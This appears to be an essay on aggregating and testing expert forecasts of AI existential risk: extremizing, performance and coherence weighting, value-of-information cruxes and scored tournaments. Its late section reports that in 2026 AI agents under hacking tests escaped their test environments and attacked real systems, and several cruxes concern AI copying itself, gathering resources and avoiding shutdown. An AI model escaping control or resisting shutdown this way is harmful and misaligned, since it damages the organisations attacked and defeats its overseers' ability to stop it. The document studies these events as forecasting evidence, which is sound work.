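On ordinary questions, the geometric mean has usually done better. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, collected forecasts from more than 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events. Their method, an extremized average of log-odds, beat several widely used rules. The best extremizing power for their data was somewhere between about 1.2 and 3.9, which leaves an organiser a wide range to choose from. Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, corrected the individual forecasts for miscalibration before averaging their log-odds. This improved the Brier score by 26.7% compared with simple averaging and did better on 86% of the problems.

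Baron and colleagues studied 80 questions with two possible outcomes, from the first year of a tournament with nearly 2,000 forecasters. They divided the forecasters on each question by self-rated expertise, then looked for the power that gave the best Brier score.

| Forecasts | Best power | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of experts | 2.43 | 21% |
| Median of experts | 1.78 | 9% |
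| Mean of non-experts | 3.08 | 29% |
| Median of non-experts | 2.34 | 17% |

The non-experts' forecasts needed more extremizing, as one would expect if the non-experts knew they were missing more information. After the correction, their mean forecast was slightly more accurate than the experts'. But Baron and colleagues chose these powers after the answers were known, so the same powers would probably help less on new questions.

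A larger comparison covers 899 resolved questions from Metaculus. The scores below use a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The last column gives recent forecasts more weight.

| Rule | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Geometric mean, extremized by about 1.5 | 0.126 | 0.111 |

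The rules rank in the same order in both columns, but the differences between them are modest. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the arithmetic mean more than switching to any of the other rules did. The power also matters, since a power of 2.5, tried on about 850 of the questions, scored slightly worse than no extremizing when all forecasts had equal weight.

Choosing a power from past results can go wrong if the forecasters change. Metaculus users were clearly underconfident before 2020, but much less so in the period after. A power that suited their early forecasts could have been too high for the later ones.

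Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, derive a power from theory instead. They look for the rule that does best when an adversary chooses what each expert knows in order to make the rule fail as badly as possible. Within one family of rules, the best power approaches 1.73 as the group grows. The result holds only if each extra expert adds less information than the last. That would not be true if, for instance, one expert knew how capable an AI system was, another knew its goals, and neither fact was very informative without the other. Neyman and Roughgarden also derived the result for estimates of quantities, so applying it to log-odds is a guess.

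On Metaculus, the guessed power did about as well as one chosen with hindsight. Its score improved to 0.106 when it moved forecasts away from 36%, the share of questions that resolved "yes", instead of away from 50%. Forecasters would not have known that share in advance, but the improvement supports using a realistic starting point.

### Why these results may not carry over to rare events

The Brier score depends mostly on questions with forecasts in the middle of the scale. Extremizing by raising the odds to the power 1.5 lowers a forecast of 30% to about 22%, and lowers the panel's 4.4% to 1.0%. If the lower figure is correct in each case, using the higher one worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0065 on the first question and 0.0012 on the second. The first question therefore counts nearly six times as much in choosing the power, although extremizing divides its odds by only 1.5, compared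 with 4.7 for the second.

An extremizing power fitted to ordinary questions could therefore be badly wrong for small probabilities with little effect on the average score. Forecasters in a geopolitical tournament may also have different information, since one may follow the polls and another may have lived in the country. People forecasting extinction from AI have mostly read the same arguments, which is a reason to extremize less. The results favour the geometric mean when forecasters are judging the same kind of evidence, but give little support to extremizing the 4.4% down to 1.0%.

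### Weighting people by their answers to test questions

The methods so far count each person equally. Roger Cooke's classical model, introduced in 1991, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The test usually has about ten questions from the experts' own field, with answers that the organiser knows or will learn (Cooke and Colson, 2015, *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*).

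For each question, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value for some quantity. The true value should fall below the low one 5% of the time, between the low and middle ones 45% of the time, between the middle and high ones 45% of the time, and above the high one 5% of the time. The calibration score compares these shares with what happened:

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

Here N is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in interval i, pᵢ is the share that should have, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. Roughly, C is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would look at least this bad through luck. With ten questions, and the misses spread evenly above and below, the scores would be:

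| True values outside the expert's range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.55 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 |

Experts could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges with a sensible middle value, so Cooke added an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and an organiser can give a weight of zero to anyone whose calibration score falls below a minimum. Calibration scores can differ between experts by a factor of hundreds, but information scores usually differ much less, so narrow ranges rarely make up for bad calibration.

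Experts are worth checking in this way. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, looked at 33 applications of the model between 2006 and March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Weighted combinations did better than equally weighted ones in 32 of the 33 studies, but they were tested on the same questions that had determined the weights, which gave them an unfair advantage.

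Cross-validation removes that advantage by using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the result. When 80% of the questions were used to set the weights, the weighted combinations still did better than the equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies, on a score that multiplies calibration by information. They were somewhat less well calibrated, but their ranges were much narrower. In a separate study of whether Asian carp would establish themselves in Lake Erie, the weighted combination did somewhat worse on new questions but still did better than the equally weighted one.

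Later data suggest that performance weights account for only part of the benefit. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, studied 530 experts and 580 test questions. Their baseline was an equally weighted combination of the experts' middle values. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights, then taking the median, improved on that baseline by 46%. Using performance weights as well raised the improvement to 65%. So an organiser who asks for ranges and combines them with equal weights might get most of the gain without scoring the experts.

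The main objection is that the test questions may not resemble the question that matters. An organiser studying volcanic ash or fish populations can ask about past measurements of much the same thing. For AI risk, the organiser could ask about next year's benchmark scores or spending on data centres, but nobody knows whether people who answer those questions well are also better at judging the probability of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same objection to relying on superforecasters' records.

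The weights could still change the answer greatly. If results on ten test questions gave 80% of the weight to the panel member who said 1%, and 5% to each of the others, the weighted mean would be about 5%. If the person who said 20% had done best instead, the mean would be about 19%. An organiser who can't explain why the test questions are relevant to extinction would do better to keep equal weights and use the questions to give the experts feedback on their overconfidence.

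### Weighting people by coherence

We can check whether someone's probabilities are coherent without knowing any outcomes. If someone gives a 60% chance to each of two events that cannot both happen, at least one answer must be wrong. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami applied this idea to the 50 British intelligence analysts' answers to the four-tribe puzzle. Half of the analysts had trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses.

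Each analyst gave a probability for each of the four tribes. These should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 154% for the untrained analysts and 177% for the trained ones. When the analysts judged only whether the man was friendly or hostile, the two probabilities added up to 98% and 95%, respectively. Redelmeier and colleagues found the same pattern in medicine.

Mandel and colleagues replaced each analyst's answers with the closest set that added up to 100%. For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so each loses five points. The distance d between the original and corrected sets is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is 0.10 in this case. It also determines the analyst's weight:

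weight = e^(−5d)

A perfectly coherent analyst has a weight of 1, the analyst in the example has 0.61, and someone who says 50% for all four tribes has 0.08.

The analysts' original answers differed from the correct probabilities by an average of 23 percentage points. Correcting them reduced the average error to 15 points, and taking a plain average of all 50 corrected sets reduced it to 9. Weighting by coherence gave slightly worse results than the plain average. Such weighting had improved accuracy in earlier studies of general knowledge, where Mandel and colleagues suggest that coherent people also knew more, but in the tribe puzzle everyone had the same information.

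Some of the improvement is weak evidence of good judgement by the analysts. Putting 25% on each tribe would have given an average error of 13.5 points, which is smaller than the typical analyst's error even after correction. Averaging random numbers also reduced the error about as much as averaging the analysts' answers. But averaging more analysts' answers improved the ranking of the tribes from most to least likely, while averaging more random numbers did not.

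The trial does not support training analysts in competing hypotheses. The trained group's original error was 26 points, compared with 21 for the untrained group. This difference could be due to chance, and it almost disappeared after the correction. The training did make analysts much better at recognising which items of information were useful. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the items' true usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the untrained group. In the untrained group, analysts who rated the items well were also more accurate about the tribes, but this was not true in the trained group. The trained analysts seem to have learned how to assess the evidence but not how to combine it.

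The same correction can distort small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives 2% to loss of control, 1% to misuse and 94% to neither, for a total of 97%. The closest set of numbers that adds up to 100% is one point higher for each answer, which doubles the probability of misuse. Dividing each answer by the total instead leaves misuse at about 1%. This simpler method was also slightly more accurate in the tribe puzzle, and it is the safer choice for rare events.

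Checking for coherence can show that a set of answers contains a mistake, but a person who knows nothing about AI can still give coherent answers. The tribe trial suggests using coherence checks mainly to find and fix mistakes, preferably by asking the forecaster which answer they want to change. The trial gives no reason to let the most consistent people determine the group's number.

### When one number is misleading

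Pooling works only if everyone answered the same question. No formula can combine one person's figure for any permanent loss of human control with another's for extinction. An organiser should also leave out figures that are typing errors, and avoid counting one respected member's opinion several times when others have copied it.

A panel that splits into two camps is harder to summarise. Suppose six people say 0.1% and five say 20%. The median is 0.1%, but it would jump to 20% if one person moved from the first camp to the second. The arithmetic mean is 9.1% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.2%, neither of which is close to what anyone said. The result also depends heavily on whom the organiser invited.

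In Rosenberg and colleagues' project, the sceptics' final median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. Averaging the two gives about 10%, which is five times the highest estimate any sceptic gave and half the concerned group's median.

Someone who has to act may still need the 10% average. If each camp is equally likely to be right, it is the correct probability for calculating expected losses. But a panel whose members all said 10% would have the same average, and they might gain little from further research. With two camps, settling the dispute would move the estimate to about 0.1% or 20%. The organiser should therefore publish both camps' figures, say how many people support each, and identify the question that divides them.

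## Choosing observations that would change the weights

Most of the questions that divide people over AI risk will not be answered soon. Ana thinks competition will lead developers to skip safety tests, so she gives it a likelihood ratio of 2. Ben thinks it will not, so he gives it 1.1. To test this, they need an event that could happen within a few years, that an outsider could confirm, and that would lead at least one of them to change a ratio. They might ask whether, before the end of 2028, any of the five largest developers will release its most capable model without letting outside experts test it.

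Each of them then estimates how likely this is, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The figures are invented.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 19.5% | 0.6% |
| Chance that a developer skips the tests | 70% | 20% |
| Risk if one does | 22.5% | 1% |
| Risk if none does | 12.5% | 0.5% |

They can calculate the last row from the others, because a coherent person's current estimate is the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is, as in Ord and colleagues' formula for a doubtful argument. For Ana, 0.7 × 22.5% + 0.3 × 12.5% = 19.5%. If a developer skips the tests, Ben's estimate rises to 1%, roughly what it would be if he used Ana's ratio for competition. If none does, Ana's estimate falls to 12.5%, close to the 11.8% she would give with Ben's ratio.

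### How much an answer is worth

A question can sound important and still be worth little, because the answer is almost certain or because neither answer would change anyone's estimate much. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore scored the questions in their adversarial collaboration by value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn about the catastrophe (U) from finding out whether a nearer event (C) happens:

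VOI = P(C) × KL[P(U given C), P(U)] + P(not C) × KL[P(U given not C), P(U)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. For a yes-or-no event it is:

KL[q, p] = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The logarithms here are to base 10. The result is how much the person expects to improve their score under the logarithmic rule, a proper scoring rule that takes the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Rosenberg and colleagues preferred this to counting percentage points because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

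In one of their examples, someone puts the risk at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of happening. The estimate would fall to 6.2% if the crux happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. In decibans, these changes have weights of about −7 and +1. The divergence is 0.0536 for the fall and 0.0025 for the rise, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.244, the maximum for any question. The crux provides about 5% of that.

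That was typical of the best questions in the project. When Rosenberg and colleagues selected the most informative question for each participant, the median score was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

The average of the person's two possible estimates, weighted by probability, is still 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%), because the fall would be four times as large as the rise but is only a quarter as likely. Someone who expects new evidence to raise their estimate on average already has a reason to raise it. One of the sceptics noticed this during the project. They saw about an even chance that the next seven years would change their forecast, and thought any change would almost certainly be upwards, so they decided to multiply the forecast by ten straight away.

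By the same rule, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%.

### Whether an answer would bring two people closer

Neither Ana nor Ben can expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction, but each can expect the other's to move closer to theirs. Ana puts the chance of skipped tests at 70%, so she expects Ben's estimate to average 0.85% afterwards, up from 0.6%. Ben puts that chance at only 20%, so he expects Ana's estimate to average 14.5%, down from 19.5%. Ana therefore expects the gap between them to shrink by about a quarter of a percentage point, and Ben expects it to shrink by 5 points.

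This happens because they disagree about how likely the event is. If both gave it the same probability, neither could expect the gap in percentage points to shrink. Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, similarly notes that experts and superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament agreed on many of the short-run questions, so the answers could not show which group was right about 2100.

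Value of discrimination measures how much closer two people would come, on average, once they knew the answer:

VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if C + P(not C) × D if not C]

D is their disagreement, the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. If a and b are their probabilities, this simplifies to:

D = (a − b) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b)

So D combines the gap in probability with the gap in log-odds. The two people may disagree about P(C), so Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of their odds. A question with a positive result is a convergent crux, which should reduce the disagreement, and one with a negative result is a divergent crux, which should increase it.

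The best convergent crux in the project was whether METR or a similar group would conclude, by the end of 2030, that the most advanced models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, is an organisation that tests AI systems. This was the most convergent question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions. The next-best question was the most convergent for only seven pairs.

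The table shows the answers of a typical pair, under the pseudonyms Rosenberg and colleagues gave them.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if there is one | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if there is none | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A finding of dangerous capabilities would widen the gap between Yael and Blake in percentage points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. The question is still convergent, meaning that it should reduce their disagreement on average, because both think the finding is unlikely and its absence would reassure Yael. The geometric mean of their odds gives the finding a 22% chance, and at that probability their disagreement, D, falls by 5.35% on average. Rosenberg and colleagues apply the 5.35% to the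 22.7-point gap and report a narrowing of 1.2 points, but averaging the two possible gaps directly gives a narrowing of 1.0 point.

Even that figure depends on the compromise over P(C). The expected gap stays at 22.7 points using Yael's own 31.5%, but shrinks by about 1.8 points using Blake's 15%. Yael therefore has no reason to expect the question to narrow the gap, while Blake expects her estimate to move part of the way towards his.

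### What each side wanted to know

The two groups learned most from different questions. The table gives the value of information for the median member of each group, as a percentage of the maximum. All the questions have a deadline of about 2030.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk from AI at 5% or more? | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Will at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates? | 0% | 2.43% |
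| Will an evaluator find the three dangerous capabilities? | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Will top superforecasters think a technology that could cause extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100? | 0.45% | 0% |
| Will two major powers be officially at war for at least a year? | Almost 0% | 2.04% |
| Will experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment? | 0.01% | 1.51% |
| Will US economic growth average at least 4% a year? | 0% | 0% |

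Many sceptics thought that killing everyone would be hard, so they wanted to know about lethal technology. The concerned participants mostly wanted to know whether researchers could make AI systems safe. Both groups gave a theoretical solution to alignment a 5% chance. Such a solution would cut the concerned group's median risk estimate from 25% to 2% but leave the sceptics' median unchanged. Research that answered one group's main question would often do little to persuade the other group.

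The question about economic growth scored zero because many participants saw no clear link between growth and the risk, and because the United States had grown that fast in the late 1990s without AI. Five other questions scored zero for the median member of each group, including whether AI would write successful apps and academic review articles, and whether the US government would require safety tests. Several measures of AI ability also ranked low. If an AI system solved one of a list of famous mathematical problems, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the concerned group's would be 20% instead of about 24%.

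A low score can also result from how a question is worded. Both groups thought instrumental convergence was important, but a question about whether researchers would publish four examples of it scored zero. One participant expected such examples to be easy to produce, so they would not have been very surprising.

Each group's most informative question was about whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants saw such a change more as a sign that convincing new evidence had turned up than as a reason to follow the crowd. But knowing that other people's future opinions would be informative doesn't tell anyone what evidence to look for, and if every superforecaster waited for the median superforecaster to change their forecast, none of them would change.

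The question about alignment researchers was also the most divergent. In one typical pair, Riley (concerned) put the risk at 30% and Claire (a sceptic) put it at one in a billion. Riley would fall to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and rise to 33.8% if they did not, while Claire would not move in either case. Riley gave the halving a 20% chance and Claire gave it 1%, so the most likely outcome was that Riley would become more worried and the gap would widen. When the two possible gaps are weighted by the compromise probability, the expected gap is about 3 percentage points wider than the original.

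Very rapid economic growth was divergent for another reason. People disagreed about what it would mean for AI risk. The question asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. It was more informative for the concerned group than any question with an earlier deadline, at 8.9% of the maximum. But of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would indicate higher risk, eight thought it would indicate lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that an AI able to produce so much growth would be powerful enough to be dangerous, while others reasoned that people must have learned to control it.

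*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests that people often disagree because they see the world differently, and that a forecaster can try putting their own probabilities into the structure of someone else's model. This could help where a list of shared questions does not, because the structure shows which events the other person thinks are connected.

### How far to trust these answers

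Participants spent about ten minutes on most questions, and some answers changed a great deal when they had longer. One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. The concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe if such disasters occurred was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the one-hour version, so what had seemed a cause for alarm became reassuring. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

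Most of the rankings were also uncertain because each group had only eleven people. Rosenberg and colleagues tested the rankings by drawing new groups of eleven at random from the same participants, with repeats allowed. The question about superforecasters' opinions ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the sceptics' redrawn groups, but the order of the lower-ranked questions was mostly noise.

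People may also misjudge how they would react. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates. Yet three of them lowered their estimates in 2023, one from 60% to 30%, partly because AI risk was getting more attention. These events were not identical to the policies they had considered, but the contrast is a reason to check predicted changes of mind against real ones.

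The wording of a conditional forecast can also be ambiguous. A forecaster who says the risk would be higher if governments passed strict AI laws may mean that the laws would do harm, or only that governments would pass them after something had gone badly wrong. Most participants seem to have answered in the second sense, which is the right one for measuring evidence. Finding out whether a law would reduce the risk requires a different question.

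### Finding questions through interviews

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a more systematic way to find informative questions. A conditional tree is a simple Bayesian network that ends in the event the forecaster cares about. In this study, that event was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. An interview usually went as follows:

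1. The interviewee estimated the probability of extinction from AI by 2100.
2. They suggested events with at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, that would raise the estimate a lot.
3. They chose the best one, made it more specific and gave a new estimate on the assumption that it had happened.
4. They repeated this for one or two later dates, assuming that the earlier events had happened.

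McCaslin and colleagues turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, which helped the researchers choose a smaller set. The same eight then spent about 20 minutes on each question in that set, and eleven concerned experts each answered a few. For comparison, the superforecasters also answered ten popular questions about AI from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

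The table shows the superforecasters' average value of information for the best five interview questions and the best popular one, again as a percentage of the maximum.

| Question | Value |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths by 2050, with an ineffectual response? | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems deprive many people of basic freedoms or resources by 2030? | 3.55% |
| How much revenue will deep learning bring in by 2030? | 1.68% |
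| Will developers try to shut down an AI by 2050 because it sought power? | 1.59% |
| Will pathogens that could cause extinction be feasible by 2030? | 1.37% |
| Popular question: will OpenAI announce that it has solved the main problems of aligning superhuman AI? | 0.28% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions with a deadline of 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For later deadlines they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

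The comparison somewhat favours the interviews. Forecasting sites don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction, while McCaslin and colleagues picked most of theirs from the 75 partly because the same superforecasters had found them informative. The scores are also averages over about eight people, so one person with a strong opinion can decide the ranking. One such person raised the score of the question about basic freedoms, which asks whether AI systems will do things like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. Still, that question ranked first among the 2030 questions for both the superforecasters and the experts.

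The one-minute filter did not work well for the experts. They ranked a question about AI systems making purchases on their own second among the questions for 2030, even though the researchers had picked it at random from those that had done badly in the filter. A scaled-down version of the method might therefore do better with fewer questions and more time for each. McCaslin and colleagues also suggest using language models or members of the public to help write and sort the questions.

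Questions can overlap, as considerations can, so two that would each provide 5% of the maximum might not provide 10% together. The adversarial collaboration did not ask about combinations, but McCaslin and colleagues asked the superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of answers to four of the best questions, so a forecaster can see how much each answer adds to the rest. Ten questions would have 1,024 combinations, so the method suits only a short list.

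In August 2024, Metaculus opened the question of extinction and the four most informative indicators to public forecasts (*Conditional Trees*, 2024). It also asked forecasters how likely extinction would be given each answer to each indicator.

### The 2023 questions in late 2026

Most of the collaboration's questions are due to resolve by 2030, but events have already brought two closer to an answer. In 2026, AI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke out of their test environments and attacked real organisations' computer systems. Developers stopped agents and paused some training.

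One 2023 question asked whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed power-seeking behaviour, which included hacking on its own initiative and getting around attempts to restrict it. This has now happened on a generous reading, but on a strict one, stopping some agents or pausing training is not the same as disabling the system, and an agent that breaks out during a hacking test may be pursuing its assigned task too aggressively instead of acting on its own initiative.

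In 2023, the median sceptic gave this event a 5% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 30%. If it happened, the groups' median estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe would be 0.2% and 30%, respectively. So the two groups would still be nearly 30 percentage points apart even if everyone accepted that it had happened.

The best shared crux, about the three dangerous capabilities, is also closer to being answered yes. An agent that escapes from a test and breaks into other systems has shown some ability to evade control and gain resources. But the answer is yes only if an evaluator concludes that the most advanced models can also make workable plans to copy themselves and can avoid being shut down, in real conditions or a close simulation. One sceptic foresaw that models might meet these criteria "only barely", and thought that a yes would lead people to work harder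 on safeguards.

Disputes of this kind are likely whenever a question covers a range of events. If the question is about an AI that avoids shutdown, someone who expects AI to be dangerous may imagine an alarming case, while someone who does not may imagine a harmless one that technically counts. They can reduce the problem by describing a mild and a serious version in advance and estimating each separately.

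Someone has to ask the same people again to find out whether the events of 2026 have changed their weights. The forecasts from 2023 show only how participants expected to react. Morris wrote that the institute wanted to ask the tournament's participants to update their long-run forecasts once the short-run questions had been answered. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that when the questions start to resolve in 2030, someone should check whether forecasters change their views as they predicted. Until someone makes such a comparison, the 5% narrowing remains a prediction about how people will respond to evidence.

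The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same experts repeatedly, so researchers can see which experts changed their estimates and compare those changes with what the experts had expected to happen. If the median estimate differs between two separate surveys, the reason may be that different people answered.

Forecasts of AI progress alone would not be enough for this purpose, because the two groups in the adversarial collaboration largely agreed about how capable AI would be by 2100 but disagreed about the risk. To measure a change in weight, a panel needs each member's estimate of the risk, the chance they give a nearer event, and the risk estimate they would expect to give if that event happened. After the event, it needs their new estimate and their reasons for it. If Ana had predicted that her estimate would rise from 19.5% to 22.5% but it rose only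 to 20%, her reasons could show whether the skipped tests had worried her less than she expected or whether other, better news had offset them.

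## Testing a method on questions whose answers are known

Nobody can score Ana's and Ben's forecasts of existential catastrophe. The usual substitute is to test the same people, or the same method, on questions that do resolve, such as next year's elections or the price of solar panels, and then to trust whichever did best. This assumes that skill on those questions carries over to forecasting existential catastrophe.

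The assumption is safest when the two sets cover a similar subject, a similar time span and events of similar rarity. A forecaster who follows elections closely may know little about AI, and one who can predict events six months ahead may have no idea what will happen by 2100. Most scored questions are about events that a sensible person would give a probability between 5% and 95%, so they can't show whether a forecaster can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% one.

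There are some reasons to expect forecasting skill to carry over to questions that cannot be tested. The psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run the Good Judgment Project, a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments that identified the first superforecasters. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best forecasters scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge, thought more open-mindedly, and spent more time deliberating and updating. Of these, only political knowledge is specific to one subject. But frequent updating helps most when relevant news arrives steadily, which may not happen for a question about 2100.

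Testing a method is quicker than testing a person, because a researcher can apply the method to old questions. But the known answers can leak into the test. *AI forecasting in 2026* is skeptical of several claims that language models can match superforecasters, because those claims rest on tests of this kind, and it recommends live tournaments instead. People have the same problem when they test a method on past questions, since they may choose the reference class that they know gives the right answer.

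### The tournament's first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked the same people about the next few years and about existential risk. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (September 2025), the institute reported how they did on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Those 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. Participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022, and the questions had resolved by mid-2025, so the longest forecasts looked about three years ahead.

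Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations above the least accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

The groups differed more on individual subjects. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved.

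| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Each row gives a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 4 in favour of the experts. All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so anyone who foresaw that improvement would have done well on all four. If the results count as one piece of evidence, the ratio is only about 3, compared with a combined ratio of about 65 if they were independent.

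On climate technology, the superforecasters came closer than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both climate technology and AI, so their better record on AI may come from general optimism about technology as well as from knowledge of AI.

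Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, that would lift an average participant to about the 84th percentile. But taking the median could not correct a mistake that nearly everyone made, such as expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Even the medians had only a weak advantage over the first rule and no clear advantage over the second. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or about slow-moving quantities. Neither rule helps with existential risk. The no-change rule puts the chance of extinction at zero and would be right every year until extinction happened, and the trend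 rule has no past human extinctions to extrapolate from.

### Accuracy and opinions about the long run

The institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate participants had also been the most worried about 2100, or the least, that would have been a reason to move towards their view.

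Short-run skill may still have a bearing on long-run judgement. The calculation compares people's short-run accuracy with their long-run estimates, since nobody yet knows how accurate those estimates are. Suppose that skill carries over perfectly and the true risk is 1%. The best forecasters all say 1%, while half of the others say 0.1% and half say 10%. On a logarithmic scale, accuracy would then have no correlation with the size of the estimate, even though the best forecasters were exactly right. It would be more useful to test whether accurate people's estimates lie closer together than those of inaccurate people. If they did, the value they clustered around would deserve extra weight, though people can also agree because they share a mistake.

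A score from 38 questions is also a rough measure of skill. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and opinion would appear as only 0.15, which is about the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant with 169 participants. The participants also gave similar answers to many of the questions, which makes it harder to distinguish them by skill once the outcomes are known. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the tournament's participants agreed much more about AI in the near term than about its risks.

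A newer test had a similar result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people's answers to a survey about AI in 2025. Most respondents were early in their careers, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Half expected such machines by 2030, and they were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

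Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same test scores and still disagree about when AI will replace human workers, because one of them considers the scores a weaker sign of progress towards that point than the other does. Forecasting test scores correctly, however many times, would not settle this dispute over their relevance.

The survey also suggests that skill at forecasting one kind of question may not carry over very well to another, even within one subject and one year. The median forecasts were almost exactly right for two of five benchmarks. They were 40% against an actual 40.7% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, and 1.1 against 1.13 on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. But the forecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2%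 of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Existential risk depends on what AI does in the world, which these forecasters were worse at predicting.

Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421. But her 2020 biological anchors model had greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, so her record looks very different depending on the time span and the question.

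### Forecasts over 25 years

Longer tests are rare. Luke Muehlhauser searched for old forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead but learned little from them, as he explains in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. Many were too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying what would count as reliable. Others were precise but hard to check, such as a 1980 prediction that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. The forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple rule to compare their predictions with, so many correct predictions might only mean that the questions were easy.

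The Good Judgment Project avoided most of these problems, but most of its forecasts were for events one to six months ahead. Its superforecasters were about as good at picking the more likely outcome a year ahead as four months ahead, while ordinary forecasters did little better than chance at a year. That is encouraging, but a year is a tiny fraction of the time until 2100.

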